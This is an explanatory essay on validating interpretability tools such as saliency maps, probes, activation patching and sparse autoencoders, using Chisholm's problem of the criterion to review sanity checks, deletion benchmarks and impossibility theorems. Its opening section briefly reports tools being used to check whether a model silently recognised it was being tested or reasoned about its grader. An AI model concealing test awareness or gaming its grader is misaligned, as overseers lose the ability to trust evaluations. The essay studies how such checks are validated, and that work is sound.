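# Validating interpretability tools without a known answer: the problem of the criterion in probing and feature attribution

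## The problem of the criterion and the tools it applies to

Interpretability is the study of how to explain machine-learning models in terms people can understand. Most of these models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic involving millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are mostly right. The finished network may sort photographs or write computer code, but the engineers who trained it usually cannot say how it does so. Researchers have therefore developed interpretability tools, which are procedures that take a trained network and return a claim about what in the input, or inside the network, produces its behaviour.

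Such a claim may be false, and the obvious way to check it is against the ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the tool. For almost every trained network, nobody knows that answer, and this problem is worst where people most want to use the tools. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the AI company Anthropic, which used interpretability tools in its published reports on the models Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. The questions included whether a model had recognised that it was being tested without mentioning it, and whether it was reasoning about its grader. No other method could confirm the answers, and the reports hedge most of them.

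Philosophers have long known a difficulty of the same shape, which they call the problem of the criterion.

### Chisholm's two questions

The problem is ancient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces it to Book 2 of the *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by the Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus. Its place in present-day philosophy is mostly the work of the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, an essay that goes back to a lecture of 1973, starts from two questions:

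- (A) What do we know?
- (B) How do we decide, in a particular case, whether we know?

Answering either question seems to require answering the other first. Chisholm explains why with a pile of apples, an image from Descartes. Sorting the good apples from the bad is easy because everyone recognises the look, feel and taste of a good apple. Sorting a pile of beliefs requires a method, and methods can also be good or bad. We could look for a second method to identify the good methods, but we would then need a third to check the second, and so on. In practice, people say that observation, logic and the theory of probability are good methods because they produce good beliefs. That reply presupposes that we can already recognise good beliefs, so a sceptic will ask why we needed a method to identify them.

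The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the problem more generally, as the questions of which propositions are true and how we can tell. Neither question is about the nature of truth, since a person could have a complete theory of what truth is and still not know which propositions to accept.

Chisholm saw three possible responses. A particularist assumes an answer to (A), holding that there are things we plainly know and that we can study them to work out what marks a case of knowledge. Chisholm's examples are Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, and G. E. Moore, who would hold up a hand and reject any theory implying that he could not know it was a hand. A methodist assumes an answer to (B) and uses it to sort beliefs. John Locke was a methodist in this sense, because he began with the rule that a credible belief must derive from sense experience. The sceptic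 holds that we cannot answer either question without first answering the other, and concludes that we can answer neither.

Chisholm raises two objections to methodism. The first, which applies to every kind of methodism, is that the criterion is "very broad and far-reaching and at the same time ...". Locke never explained how he arrived at his rule about sense experience, and it is a strange starting point for someone who wants to proceed cautiously from one observation to the next. The second objection is to empiricism in particular. When David Hume applied the empiricist rule strictly, it excluded genuine knowledge along with false claims to knowledge, leaving him with knowledge of present sensations but none of trees, houses or other people. A different criterion might exclude less genuine knowledge, and Chisholm allows that someone might one day find a better version of methodism.

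Chisholm sided with the particularists. On this view, we should trust the senses and memory unless we have a reason to doubt them on a particular occasion. We then generalise from the beliefs that remain, much as Aristotle fitted the rules of the syllogism to arguments that people already recognised as good or bad.

But Chisholm did not think that this solved the problem. He ends the essay by admitting that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question". The particularist can only assume that the starting cases are cases of knowledge, because supporting them with a criterion would be methodism. The methodist can only assume that the criterion is correct, because supporting it with the true beliefs it delivers would be particularism. Scepticism is no better off, because it assumes that neither question has an answer independent of the other. Chisholm's only closing argument for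 particularism is that we do, after all, know many things. The Internet Encyclopedia fairly remarks that this restates the assumption without defending it. Later philosophers have proposed other replies, some of which let cases and criteria correct each other.

### The same questions about a neural network

For a neural network, the questions become which explanations of the model are true and how we can tell whether a tool's explanation is true. The criterion circle arises because researchers need explanations they know to be true in order to test a tool, but they need a tool or some other test they already trust to identify those explanations.

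Interpretability researchers have encountered the same problem, usually without drawing on the philosophy. Jessica Rumbelow discusses it in a post called *The Ground Truth Problem (Or, Why Evaluating Interpretability Methods Is Hard)*. Two tools might examine a network that recognises cats, with one indicating that the network relies on ears and whiskers and the other that it relies on eyes and tails. Both explanations are easy to understand, and nothing in either shows which is right. Rumbelow thinks it is worth running sanity checks and discarding tools that fail, but these checks remove only the obviously bad tools and don't help when two tools pass but disagree. Asking which explanation looks more sensible doesn't help either, because a person's idea of how to recognise a cat is not evidence of how the network does it.

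The comparison with Chisholm fails in one respect, because interpretability researchers have less to start from than his particularist does. Moore could hold up his hand as an obvious example of something he knew. Chisholm's particularist can draw on a lifetime of seeing and remembering, mostly without trouble, and can reasonably trust the senses by default. Hardly any statement about the inside of a large network is as obvious as Moore's. The tools are also recent, and the problem of the criterion makes it hard to establish a record of successes that would justify trusting them in the same way.

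In another respect, the tools seem to have the advantage over a person, who cannot step outside experience to compare it with the world. An engineer can read every weight in a network and repeat every multiplication. The weights and architecture together determine the network's output for every possible input. Why, then, are the weights not themselves the ground truth?

Sheer size is part of the answer. Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model that Karvonen and colleagues studied, has about 27 billion weights, as its name indicates, and a list of 27 billion numbers explains nothing to anybody. But the trouble remains in a network small enough to write on one line:

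f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Its output is 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. When both are on, one way to measure how much x₁ contributes to the output is to switch it off. The output rises from 0 to 1, so x₁ contributed −1. Another way is to start with both inputs off, switch them on one at a time, and average the effect of x₁ over the two possible orders. Switching x₁ on raises the output by 1 if it goes first and lowers it by 1 if it goes second, so its average contribution is 0. Both calculations are exact. They give different answers because they define "contribution" differently, and inspecting the weights can't settle which definition to use.

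Descriptions of the parts run into a similar problem. The term max(0, x₁ − x₂) might detect "x₁ without x₂" or measure how much x₁ exceeds x₂, and the two descriptions agree whenever each input is 0 or 1. So we can know every number in a network without knowing its role, either because the question about its role is vague or because several answers fit all the behavior we have observed.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) holds that this vagueness affects much of the field. Several popular tools consist only of an algorithm, with no separate statement of the problem it should solve. The algorithm then defines its own problem, so it can hardly fail. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Fumerton distinguished two problems of the criterion: identifying which sources give us knowledge, and stating the conditions under which the word "knowledge"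 applies at all. Someone validating an interpretability tool faces both problems, and solving one may leave the other unsolved.

### The tools

Most of the tools below belong to mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that tries to work out the computation inside a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work, and its contributors include Rumbelow and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. When a network processes an input, each stage of the arithmetic produces a list of intermediate numbers, called activations. Unlike the network's weights, activations change from one input to the next.

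**Feature attribution** scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For the cat recogniser, the parts are pixels. A common method is to calculate how fast the network's "cat" score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. This is the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ for pixel i, and it can be computed for all the pixels at once. Another method is to cover a patch of the photograph, run the network again and record how far the "cat" score falls. In a 224 by 224 image, shading each of the 50,176 pixel positions by its score produces a picture called a saliency map. A map that is bright around the ears suggests that the network relied on the ears. However, two reasonable methods can disagree, as the one-line network above showed.

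**Probes** are small classifiers that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model registers the tense of a sentence. The researcher feeds it a thousand sentences, half in the past tense and half in the present, and saves the activations h from one layer for each sentence. The probe then learns a weight vector w and a constant b such that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for the past and near 0 for the present, where σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. If the probe correctly classifies 95 per cent of the sentences it was not trained on, the activations at that layer contain enough information to recover the tense. This accuracy does not show whether the language model uses that information.

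**Activation patching** intervenes on a model to test whether it uses the information in an internal value. The researcher replaces that value with the one it takes on another input, then looks at how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the technique with Italy and France. In an experiment along those lines, a researcher might start with a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on the same sentence about Italy and saves the activations, then reruns the French sentence with one activation overwritten by its Italian counterpart. If the model now answers "Rome", the overwritten activation carried information about the country that the model needed for its answer. The change is usually only partial, so researchers measure how far the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris" has moved, on a scale where 0 is the untouched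 French run and 1 is the Italian run. Repeating this for each component maps where in the network the country matters.

**Circuits** are subsets of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carry out a particular task. For example, if a text mentions Ada Lovelace on its first page and uses the word "Ada" again on its third, a good language model will predict "Lovelace" as the next word. It can do so with two components. The earlier one marks every position with the word just before it, so the position of "Lovelace" is marked "after Ada". At the second "Ada", the later one finds a position with that mark and copies the word there. Calling these two components the circuit for the task means claiming that they perform it and that the rest of the network isn't needed. A researcher can test this by freezing the rest at typical values and checking whether the model still predicts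 "Lovelace". Researchers often use activation patching to find the components in the first place.

**Sparse autoencoders**, or SAEs, address the question of what to count as a component. The natural candidates are single neurons, each of which produces one of the numbers in the activations, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second, smaller model that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It works in two steps. From an activation vector h it computes a much longer list of coefficients c, none of them negative, and from c it then builds an approximation ĥ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b, in which the dⱼ are the dictionary's directions and b is a constant. Training minimises

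‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first term penalizes a poor approximation, and the second penalizes large coefficients, which in practice pushes most of them to exactly zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two. A combination of 50 directions from a dictionary of 64,000 might approximate an activation vector of 4,000 numbers. Researchers then collect the texts on which a given direction is active and label it. If direction 20,417 has a large coefficient on "pulse", "stethoscope" and "ward round" and a coefficient of zero elsewhere, they might label it "clinical medicine". In one set of experiments, Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent the 15 most active directions at each word it selected, with an automatically written description of each. The agent had to assume that the directions are units the model really computes with and that the descriptions fit them.

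### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network actually computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other, and the dangerous case for validation is one that is plausible but not faithful. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, warn that false but convincing explanations lead to unsupported confidence in AI. *Position* (2026) makes the related point that explanations for generative models, which produce text or images, can be perfectly coherent and still fail to reflect how the model behaves.

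Sextus illustrates this problem with a man who has never met Socrates and so cannot know whether a picture of him is a good likeness (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*). The man can judge whether the picture looks like a man, and perhaps whether it looks like a philosopher. A researcher who approves of a saliency map because the bright region covers the cat is in much the same position.

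A faithful explanation may even look wrong. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes ground truth about the data, meaning the features that determine the correct label, from ground truth about the model, meaning the features that influence its prediction, whether or not they should. Faithfulness concerns the second. For example, if most of the cat photographs in the training set were taken indoors, a network may learn to identify cats by the carpet. A faithful tool would then highlight the carpet, and a person who expected it to highlight the ears would probably mark it down, although it had exposed a serious fault in the network.

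Karvonen and colleagues describe a case that shows the gap between plausible and faithful explanations. They asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second. Called with 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually got the range wrong, giving 2 to 9 in the example they print. Plausible explanations include weak arithmetic and confusion about rounding. But when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. The original names had therefore misled the model, since weak arithmetic alone would have produced the error under either pair of names.

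That check worked because the explanation predicted what would happen under a different prompt, which anyone can run. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They count only claims about behaviour as explanations, so the experiment shows that the parameter names mattered but does not show what the network did with them internally. They also decline to treat the written explanations their procedure produces as ground truth, because these are often compelling but many probably miss part of the cause. Claims about probes, circuits and dictionary directions concern the inside of the network, where the equivalent experiment is harder to design and its result is harder to interpret.

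Sharkey and colleagues treat validation as a separate stage. Researchers first take a network apart, then propose what the parts do, and then test whether the proposal is right. Until that last stage, the proposal is a hypothesis, however plausible it sounds.

### Three ways to validate a tool

Researchers have tried to validate interpretability tools without first resolving this circularity. Their attempts fall into three groups, two of which correspond closely to Chisholm's responses.

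In methodist validation, researchers assume a general test of good explanations and judge tools by it. One such test is that deleting the pixels a tool rates as most important should lower the network's score more than deleting other pixels. Researchers can apply this test to any image classifier without knowing how it works, because they use the test in place of a known answer.

Under particularist validation, researchers assume that certain explanations of real models are correct, and they judge a tool by whether it independently recovers them. These explanations play the role of Moore's hand. Each is a published account of how a trained network performs some task, based on lengthy study and accepted by other researchers.

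In validation by construction, researchers build a model or data set so that they know at least part of the correct answer in advance, then check whether the tool finds it. This approach has no counterpart among Chisholm's three responses to the problem of the criterion. Researchers can set a network's weights by hand, plant a clue that the network needs in its training images, or train a language model to follow a rule without revealing it. Sharkey and colleagues discuss testing tools on known ground truth as one form of validation. It supplies true cases that do not come from any interpretability tool, but those cases concern a model made for the test. Drawing conclusions about other networks requires the transfer premise, the assumption that a tool's performance on a constructed model indicates its performance on ordinary trained ones.

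## Saliency maps judged by general tests

Most attempts to validate saliency maps have been methodist. Researchers name a property that every good map should have and check whether a tool's maps have it, so the case for the tool is only as strong as the case for that property.

Most of the tools in these tests start from the gradient, the derivative of the network's class score with respect to each pixel. Plain gradient maps look speckled, and later tools are meant to improve on them. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at every unit of the form max(0, z), which gives a cleaner picture. GradCAM uses the gradient at a late layer to highlight whole regions, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that fade from a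 baseline, usually a black image, to the photograph. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many copies of the photograph, each with different random noise added.

### Randomising the weights

An edge detector is a simple program that highlights sharp changes of brightness in an image. It needs no training and doesn't use the network, yet its output looks very much like some saliency maps and often picks out the object that the network named. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) raised the concern that a map could therefore look right without containing any information about the network. The paper proposed, as a minimal requirement, that a map explaining a trained network should depend on what the network learned, and so on its weights. For the tiny model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,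 the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. The paper tested whether this also holds for large networks.

1. Compute the map of a photograph with the trained network. One of their examples is a junco, a small bird, classified by a network called Inception v3.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers.
3. Recompute the map of the same photograph and measure how similar it is to the original.
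4. Randomise the next layer down as well, measure again, and continue until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps.

They measured similarity in several ways, including the rank correlation between the two sets of pixel scores, with and without their plus and minus signs, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. They also ran a version that randomised one layer at a time. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

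Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially as the network's weights were randomized, so both tools passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however many layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients was harder to classify. The outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when computed on absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because the tool multiplies the gradient by the input image, which remains visible whatever the gradient is.

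Adebayo and colleagues offer this as a sanity check. Nobody should use a tool that fails it to debug a network, but passing does not make a tool's maps correct. A program that seeded a random-number generator with the weights and printed the resulting dots would pass.

### Whether the failures were real

Guided Backpropagation may have failed because of the images used to test it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that Adebayo and colleagues had used. Each image contains only one digit. A network with random weights can still respond to shapes, so its map may highlight the digit. The correct map for the trained network also highlights the digit, so the two maps then look alike however good the tool is. Photographs in ImageNet, the collection used to train Inception v3, often have a similar layout,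 with one object in the middle.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks on which a trained and an untrained network should have different maps. In one, they erased the bottom half of the digit in half the images and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. In another, they placed two photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group of classes. On the second task, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the two objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. Yona and Greenfeld knew the correct map for this task because they had designed it, so this part of their argument is validation by construction, like the tests with planted clues. Their evidence is mainly example maps inspected by eye, but it is enough to show that Guided Backpropagation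 does not always ignore the weights. They conclude that the requirement, when tested carefully, may be too weak to separate the tools.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found a fault in the measure of similarity. For two maps A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

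where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, so part of their success in the test may have nothing to do with the weights.

Binder and colleagues also question whether a good map should change completely when a network's top layers are randomised, since the lower layers stay intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can either, so a faithful map must leave the lake dark both before and after. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. In ResNet-34, which has them, the scores for the 1,000 possible classes remained strongly correlated after one layer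 was randomised. The network had changed only partly, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong. Even without skip connections, strong signals tend to stay important under random weights. If every value in one group of activations is at least ten times every value in another group of the same size, their formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more to a randomly weighted unit.

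They don't dispute that a map should respond to the weights. They advise recording whether the map changes at all, and never ranking tools by how much it changes. This test still excludes edge detectors, but it can't help a researcher choose between two tools that both pass, which is the choice researchers usually face.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

The deletion test mentioned earlier is more demanding, since removing the pixels a tool ranks highest should hurt the network most. But the network has never seen photographs with most of their pixels painted over, so it may fail because they are unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network was right 76.68 per cent of the time on intact ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour,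 its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53 per cent, which shows that most of the information was still in the pictures but the original network could not use it.

Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". A tool ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The researchers replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour, train a new network of the same design from scratch on the damaged training images, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. Low accuracy counts in the tool's favour. They repeat the training five times and include two controls that take no account of the network, a random ranking and an edge filter. (Random baselines later played a similar part in tests of sparse autoencoders.)

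To illustrate the scoring, suppose each image has four pixels, each black or white at random, and the correct label is "yes" exactly when pixel 1 is white. The trained network uses only pixel 1. Tool A ranks pixel 1 first and tool B ranks pixel 3 first. For each tool, we paint its top-ranked pixel grey in every image and retrain the network.

- With tool A, nothing in the image reveals the label any more, so the new network can only guess and is right 50 per cent of the time.
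- With tool B, pixel 1 is still there, and the new network is right 100 per cent of the time.
- With a random choice of pixel in each image, pixel 1 survives in three images out of four, and the expected accuracy is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 50 = 87.5 per cent.

Tool A beats random deletion, and tool B does worse than random.

On real photographs, the best-known tools resembled tool B. The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy, in per cent, after the top-ranked 90 per cent of pixels were removed. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs.

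| Ranking used for deletion | ImageNet | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact images) | 76.68 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 |

The last two tools are variants of SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both did far better than random, while ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than random. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the gap, but they noticed that the two successful tools tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the picture.

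### What the retrained network can still read

Retraining replaces the network under study with another one. Suppose that, in the small example, pixel 2 is always a copy of pixel 1. The original network still reads only pixel 1, so tool A is still right. But once pixel 1 is grey, the new network learns to read pixel 2 and scores 100 per cent, just as it did with tool B.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very probably useful to the original network. If it doesn't fall, the pixels were either useless or duplicated elsewhere, and deleting more pixels should eventually cause a sudden drop. They tested this on artificial data in which 4 of the 16 features were informative. When they deliberately reversed the ranking of the features, ROAR correctly showed no loss of accuracy until the 12 useless ones had been removed.

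The defence works for spotting duplicates but cannot show which duplicate the network used. In the four-pixel example, a tool that ranks pixel 1 first and pixel 2 second gets 100 per cent after one deletion and 50 per cent after two. A tool that ranks them the other way round gets the same figures, even though it is wrong about the network. ROAR therefore partly measures which pixels contain information about the label, which is ground truth about the data, and only partly which pixels the original network used.

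Another difficulty is that a deletion leaves a visible shape. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good tool marks the object, the researcher paints it grey, and the new network reads the answer from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy stays high, and the good tool gets a bad score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leak with an identity from information theory. Write C for the class, M for the mask of deleted pixels, x′ for the damaged image, and I for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Then

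I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the surviving pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the mask alone. The third term offsets the second, but it falls to zero when a network can infer the mask from the image, as it can when the removed pixels are replaced with uniform grey. In practice, the masks can carry a lot of class information. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and for one tool it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for full images.

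Rong and colleagues make the deletions harder to detect by filling each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours (1/6 for each of the four adjacent pixels and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones) plus a little noise. With this method, the rankings of tools with and without retraining nearly matched, with correlations of 0.84 when they deleted the most relevant pixels first and 0.94 when they deleted the least relevant first. They therefore dropped the retraining and called the result ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD takes less than 1 per cent of the computing time needed with retraining, and it avoids the objection about retraining because it tests the original network.

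However, ROAD and ROAR share another bias, which is that both tend to give blurred maps higher scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; presented at a mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2026) tested the effect of blurring finished saliency maps. Blurring a map without using the network, the photograph or the label cannot add information about the network, so it should not improve the map's score. Yet a standard Gaussian blur improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, across three data sets, nine kinds of map and three levels of deletion. Some of the improvements were small, and the results for GradCAM were inconclusive. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one tool's maps raised its ROAR result to the level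 of the best tools.

Song and colleagues also give a two-pixel case in which the score improves while the map loses all its information about the network. The label equals pixel 1, and pixel 2 is random. The map marks pixel 1 or pixel 2 with equal probability, depending on the network, so it carries information about the network. Deleting the marked pixel leaves an average accuracy of 75 per cent, because half the time pixel 1 remains. If the map is then processed so that it always marks pixel 1, it carries no information about the network, but accuracy after deletion falls to 50 per cent, which counts as a better score.

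With photographs, the shape of the deleted area probably accounts for much of the drop in accuracy. Song and colleagues deleted 90 per cent of each bird photograph in a set, choosing the pixels without regard to the network. The retrained network was right 62 per cent of the time when the deletions were scattered, and 5 per cent when they formed one random rectangle. The best tools in Hooker's experiments, on a different set of bird photographs, also brought accuracy down to about 5 per cent. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared removed whole objects, so part of their advantage may come from deleting pixels in solid blocks, though they may also identify the right pixels.

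### When the tests give different verdicts

Plain gradients pass the randomisation test but do worse than random deletion under ROAR. Guided Backpropagation fails the randomisation test, but it clearly beat both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions each tool ranked highest and measured the fall in the class score. If a researcher trusted only one of these tests, their choice of tool would depend on which one.

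Even closely related tests can disagree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, compared several deletion tests, all without retraining, on one network trained on CIFAR-10. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first and replaced them with the average colour, the gradient multiplied by the image scored best. When they used random colours instead, the best was SHAP, which extends the averaging over orders used earlier on the one-line network. Deleting the least relevant pixels first, which should cause little damage if the tool is good, reversed the ranking and put the edge detector near the top. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, such as sky, and repainting those with the average colour destroys very little.

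The tests' rankings of the tools also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if a test ranks the tools identically on every image and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, which fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. An average over thousands of images is therefore a poor guide to which tool to trust on the next one. These figures come from a single network and task, so they show that such tests can be unreliable but not how often they are.

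Part of the disagreement comes from how deleted pixels are filled in. Rong and colleagues compared the rankings of eight tools under the two orders of deletion. With a fixed replacement colour, the rank correlation was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without, so the rankings showed almost no agreement. With their less visible filling, the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.58. They add that perfect agreement might not be desirable, because a tool could be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at ordering the important ones.

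*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes a benchmark called Meta-Rank, which evaluates tools across multiple settings. Using more settings can average out the quirks of a single data set or network, but it cannot remove a bias that all the tests share, such as the bias towards blur shared by ROAR and ROAD.

### Testing the tests

If tests conflict, researchers need a way to choose between them. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed a distinction from psychological testing: a test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Checking validity would require the correct saliency maps, which nobody has, but researchers can check reliability without them. An unreliable test cannot be valid, so checking reliability is enough to reject some tests.

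Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, turned the idea into a procedure called MetaQuantus. It addresses what they call the "Challenge of Unverifiability", which is that no one can verify a score computed from an explanation when the explanation itself can't be verified. Because the network's prediction can be observed, they use it to decide whether a change to the image or the weights is small or large, and then check how the score responds.

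MetaQuantus checks how a test's scores respond to small and disruptive changes. A small change leaves the prediction as it was, so the scores should stay much the same and the test should still rank the tools in the same order. A disruptive change alters the prediction, so the scores should be lower than before. For each kind of change, MetaQuantus checks both the distribution of the scores and a ranking, then averages the four results into a number between 0 and 1.

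On ImageNet, ten tests scored between 0.48 and 0.70. A score near 1 is hard to reach because one of its four parts is an average p-value, which would be about a half even if small changes only shifted the scores at random. Some parts were still very low. A test of how complicated a map looks ranked the tools with perfect consistency under small changes, but rarely gave lower scores after disruptive changes. The randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues scored 0.697, almost level with the top test, although its results can depend on the task and on the amount of noise in the maps.

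MetaQuantus does not escape the problem of the criterion, because it too starts from assumptions about how a good test behaves. One questionable assumption is that a test's scores should fall under disruptive changes. If a tool gives a perfectly faithful account of a network whose weights have been scrambled, a perfect test of faithfulness should still give it the top score. MetaQuantus could also favor a test that measures nothing about explanations. Suppose a "test" ignores the map and simply returns the network's confidence in its original prediction. That number would barely move under small changes and would usually drop under disruptive ones, and it would give every tool the same rank each time, so the test would probably do well in MetaQuantus.

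The same circularity reappears one level up, as one would expect from Chisholm's regress of methods. There is still some progress, because the claim that a score should stay stable under invisible noise is easier to defend than the claim that deleting important pixels should lower accuracy. But this weaker assumption supports a weaker conclusion. Hedström and colleagues claim only to assess reliability, and they say plainly that they cannot establish validity.

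### Axioms as criteria

Some researchers avoid experiments and require a tool to satisfy axioms, mathematical properties that any fair division of credit should have. Axioms are the purest form of methodist criterion, and a proof can show that a tool meets them for every network. Meeting them may not mean much, however. Tomsett and colleagues note that giving every pixel the same score satisfies several of them. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) similarly points out that Integrated Gradients satisfies well-known axioms but does badly under ROAR.

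*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about two popular axioms, completeness and linearity, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy. Completeness requires the scores of all features to add up to the difference between the network's output on the given input and its average output on a baseline. Linearity, as the paper defines it, applies when the network is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. It requires each feature's score to equal the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

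The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and wants to know how the network behaves when one feature changes by up to some amount δ. For example, would a slightly higher credit score make a loan more likely or less? It has two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest but within the feature's possible range. A black image usually satisfies the second part, as does a single training example outside the range.
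- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions with any behaviour under consideration near x and simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Under these conditions, for any rule that decides between two behaviours from the scores alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which reaches the limit, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

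A model with one feature shows why. Take x = 1 and a baseline of 0, so that completeness fixes the score at the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0. The function f(t) = t gets a score of 1 and rises at x. Now let g(t) be 3t up to t = 0.5 and 2 − t after that. Since g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, g also gets a score of 1, but it falls at x. Reading the score as "more of this feature raises the output" is therefore wrong for g, though it is right for f. The proof generalises this construction by showing that for any score and any behaviour near x, some model has both. Linearity extends the result to many features.

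Plain gradients avoid this problem if the change is small enough, because they depend only on the function's slope at x, which is +1 for f and −1 for g. They are not guaranteed to work for larger changes, where the slope at one point may be misleading.

The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so the tools might still do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues first averaged over a simple family of functions, f(t) = atⁿ − t with a drawn at random, and showed that, for suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the slope at t = 1 more than a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on eight standard data sets and tested the tools on two tasks, finding which way to change a feature and finding which features the output is sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing on both. Simpler tools, including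 gradients, sometimes did better on tabular data, but every tool was close to chance on images.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches an impossibility result from nearly opposite assumptions. It shows that adding up scores for single features cannot represent very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but scoring features in groups can.

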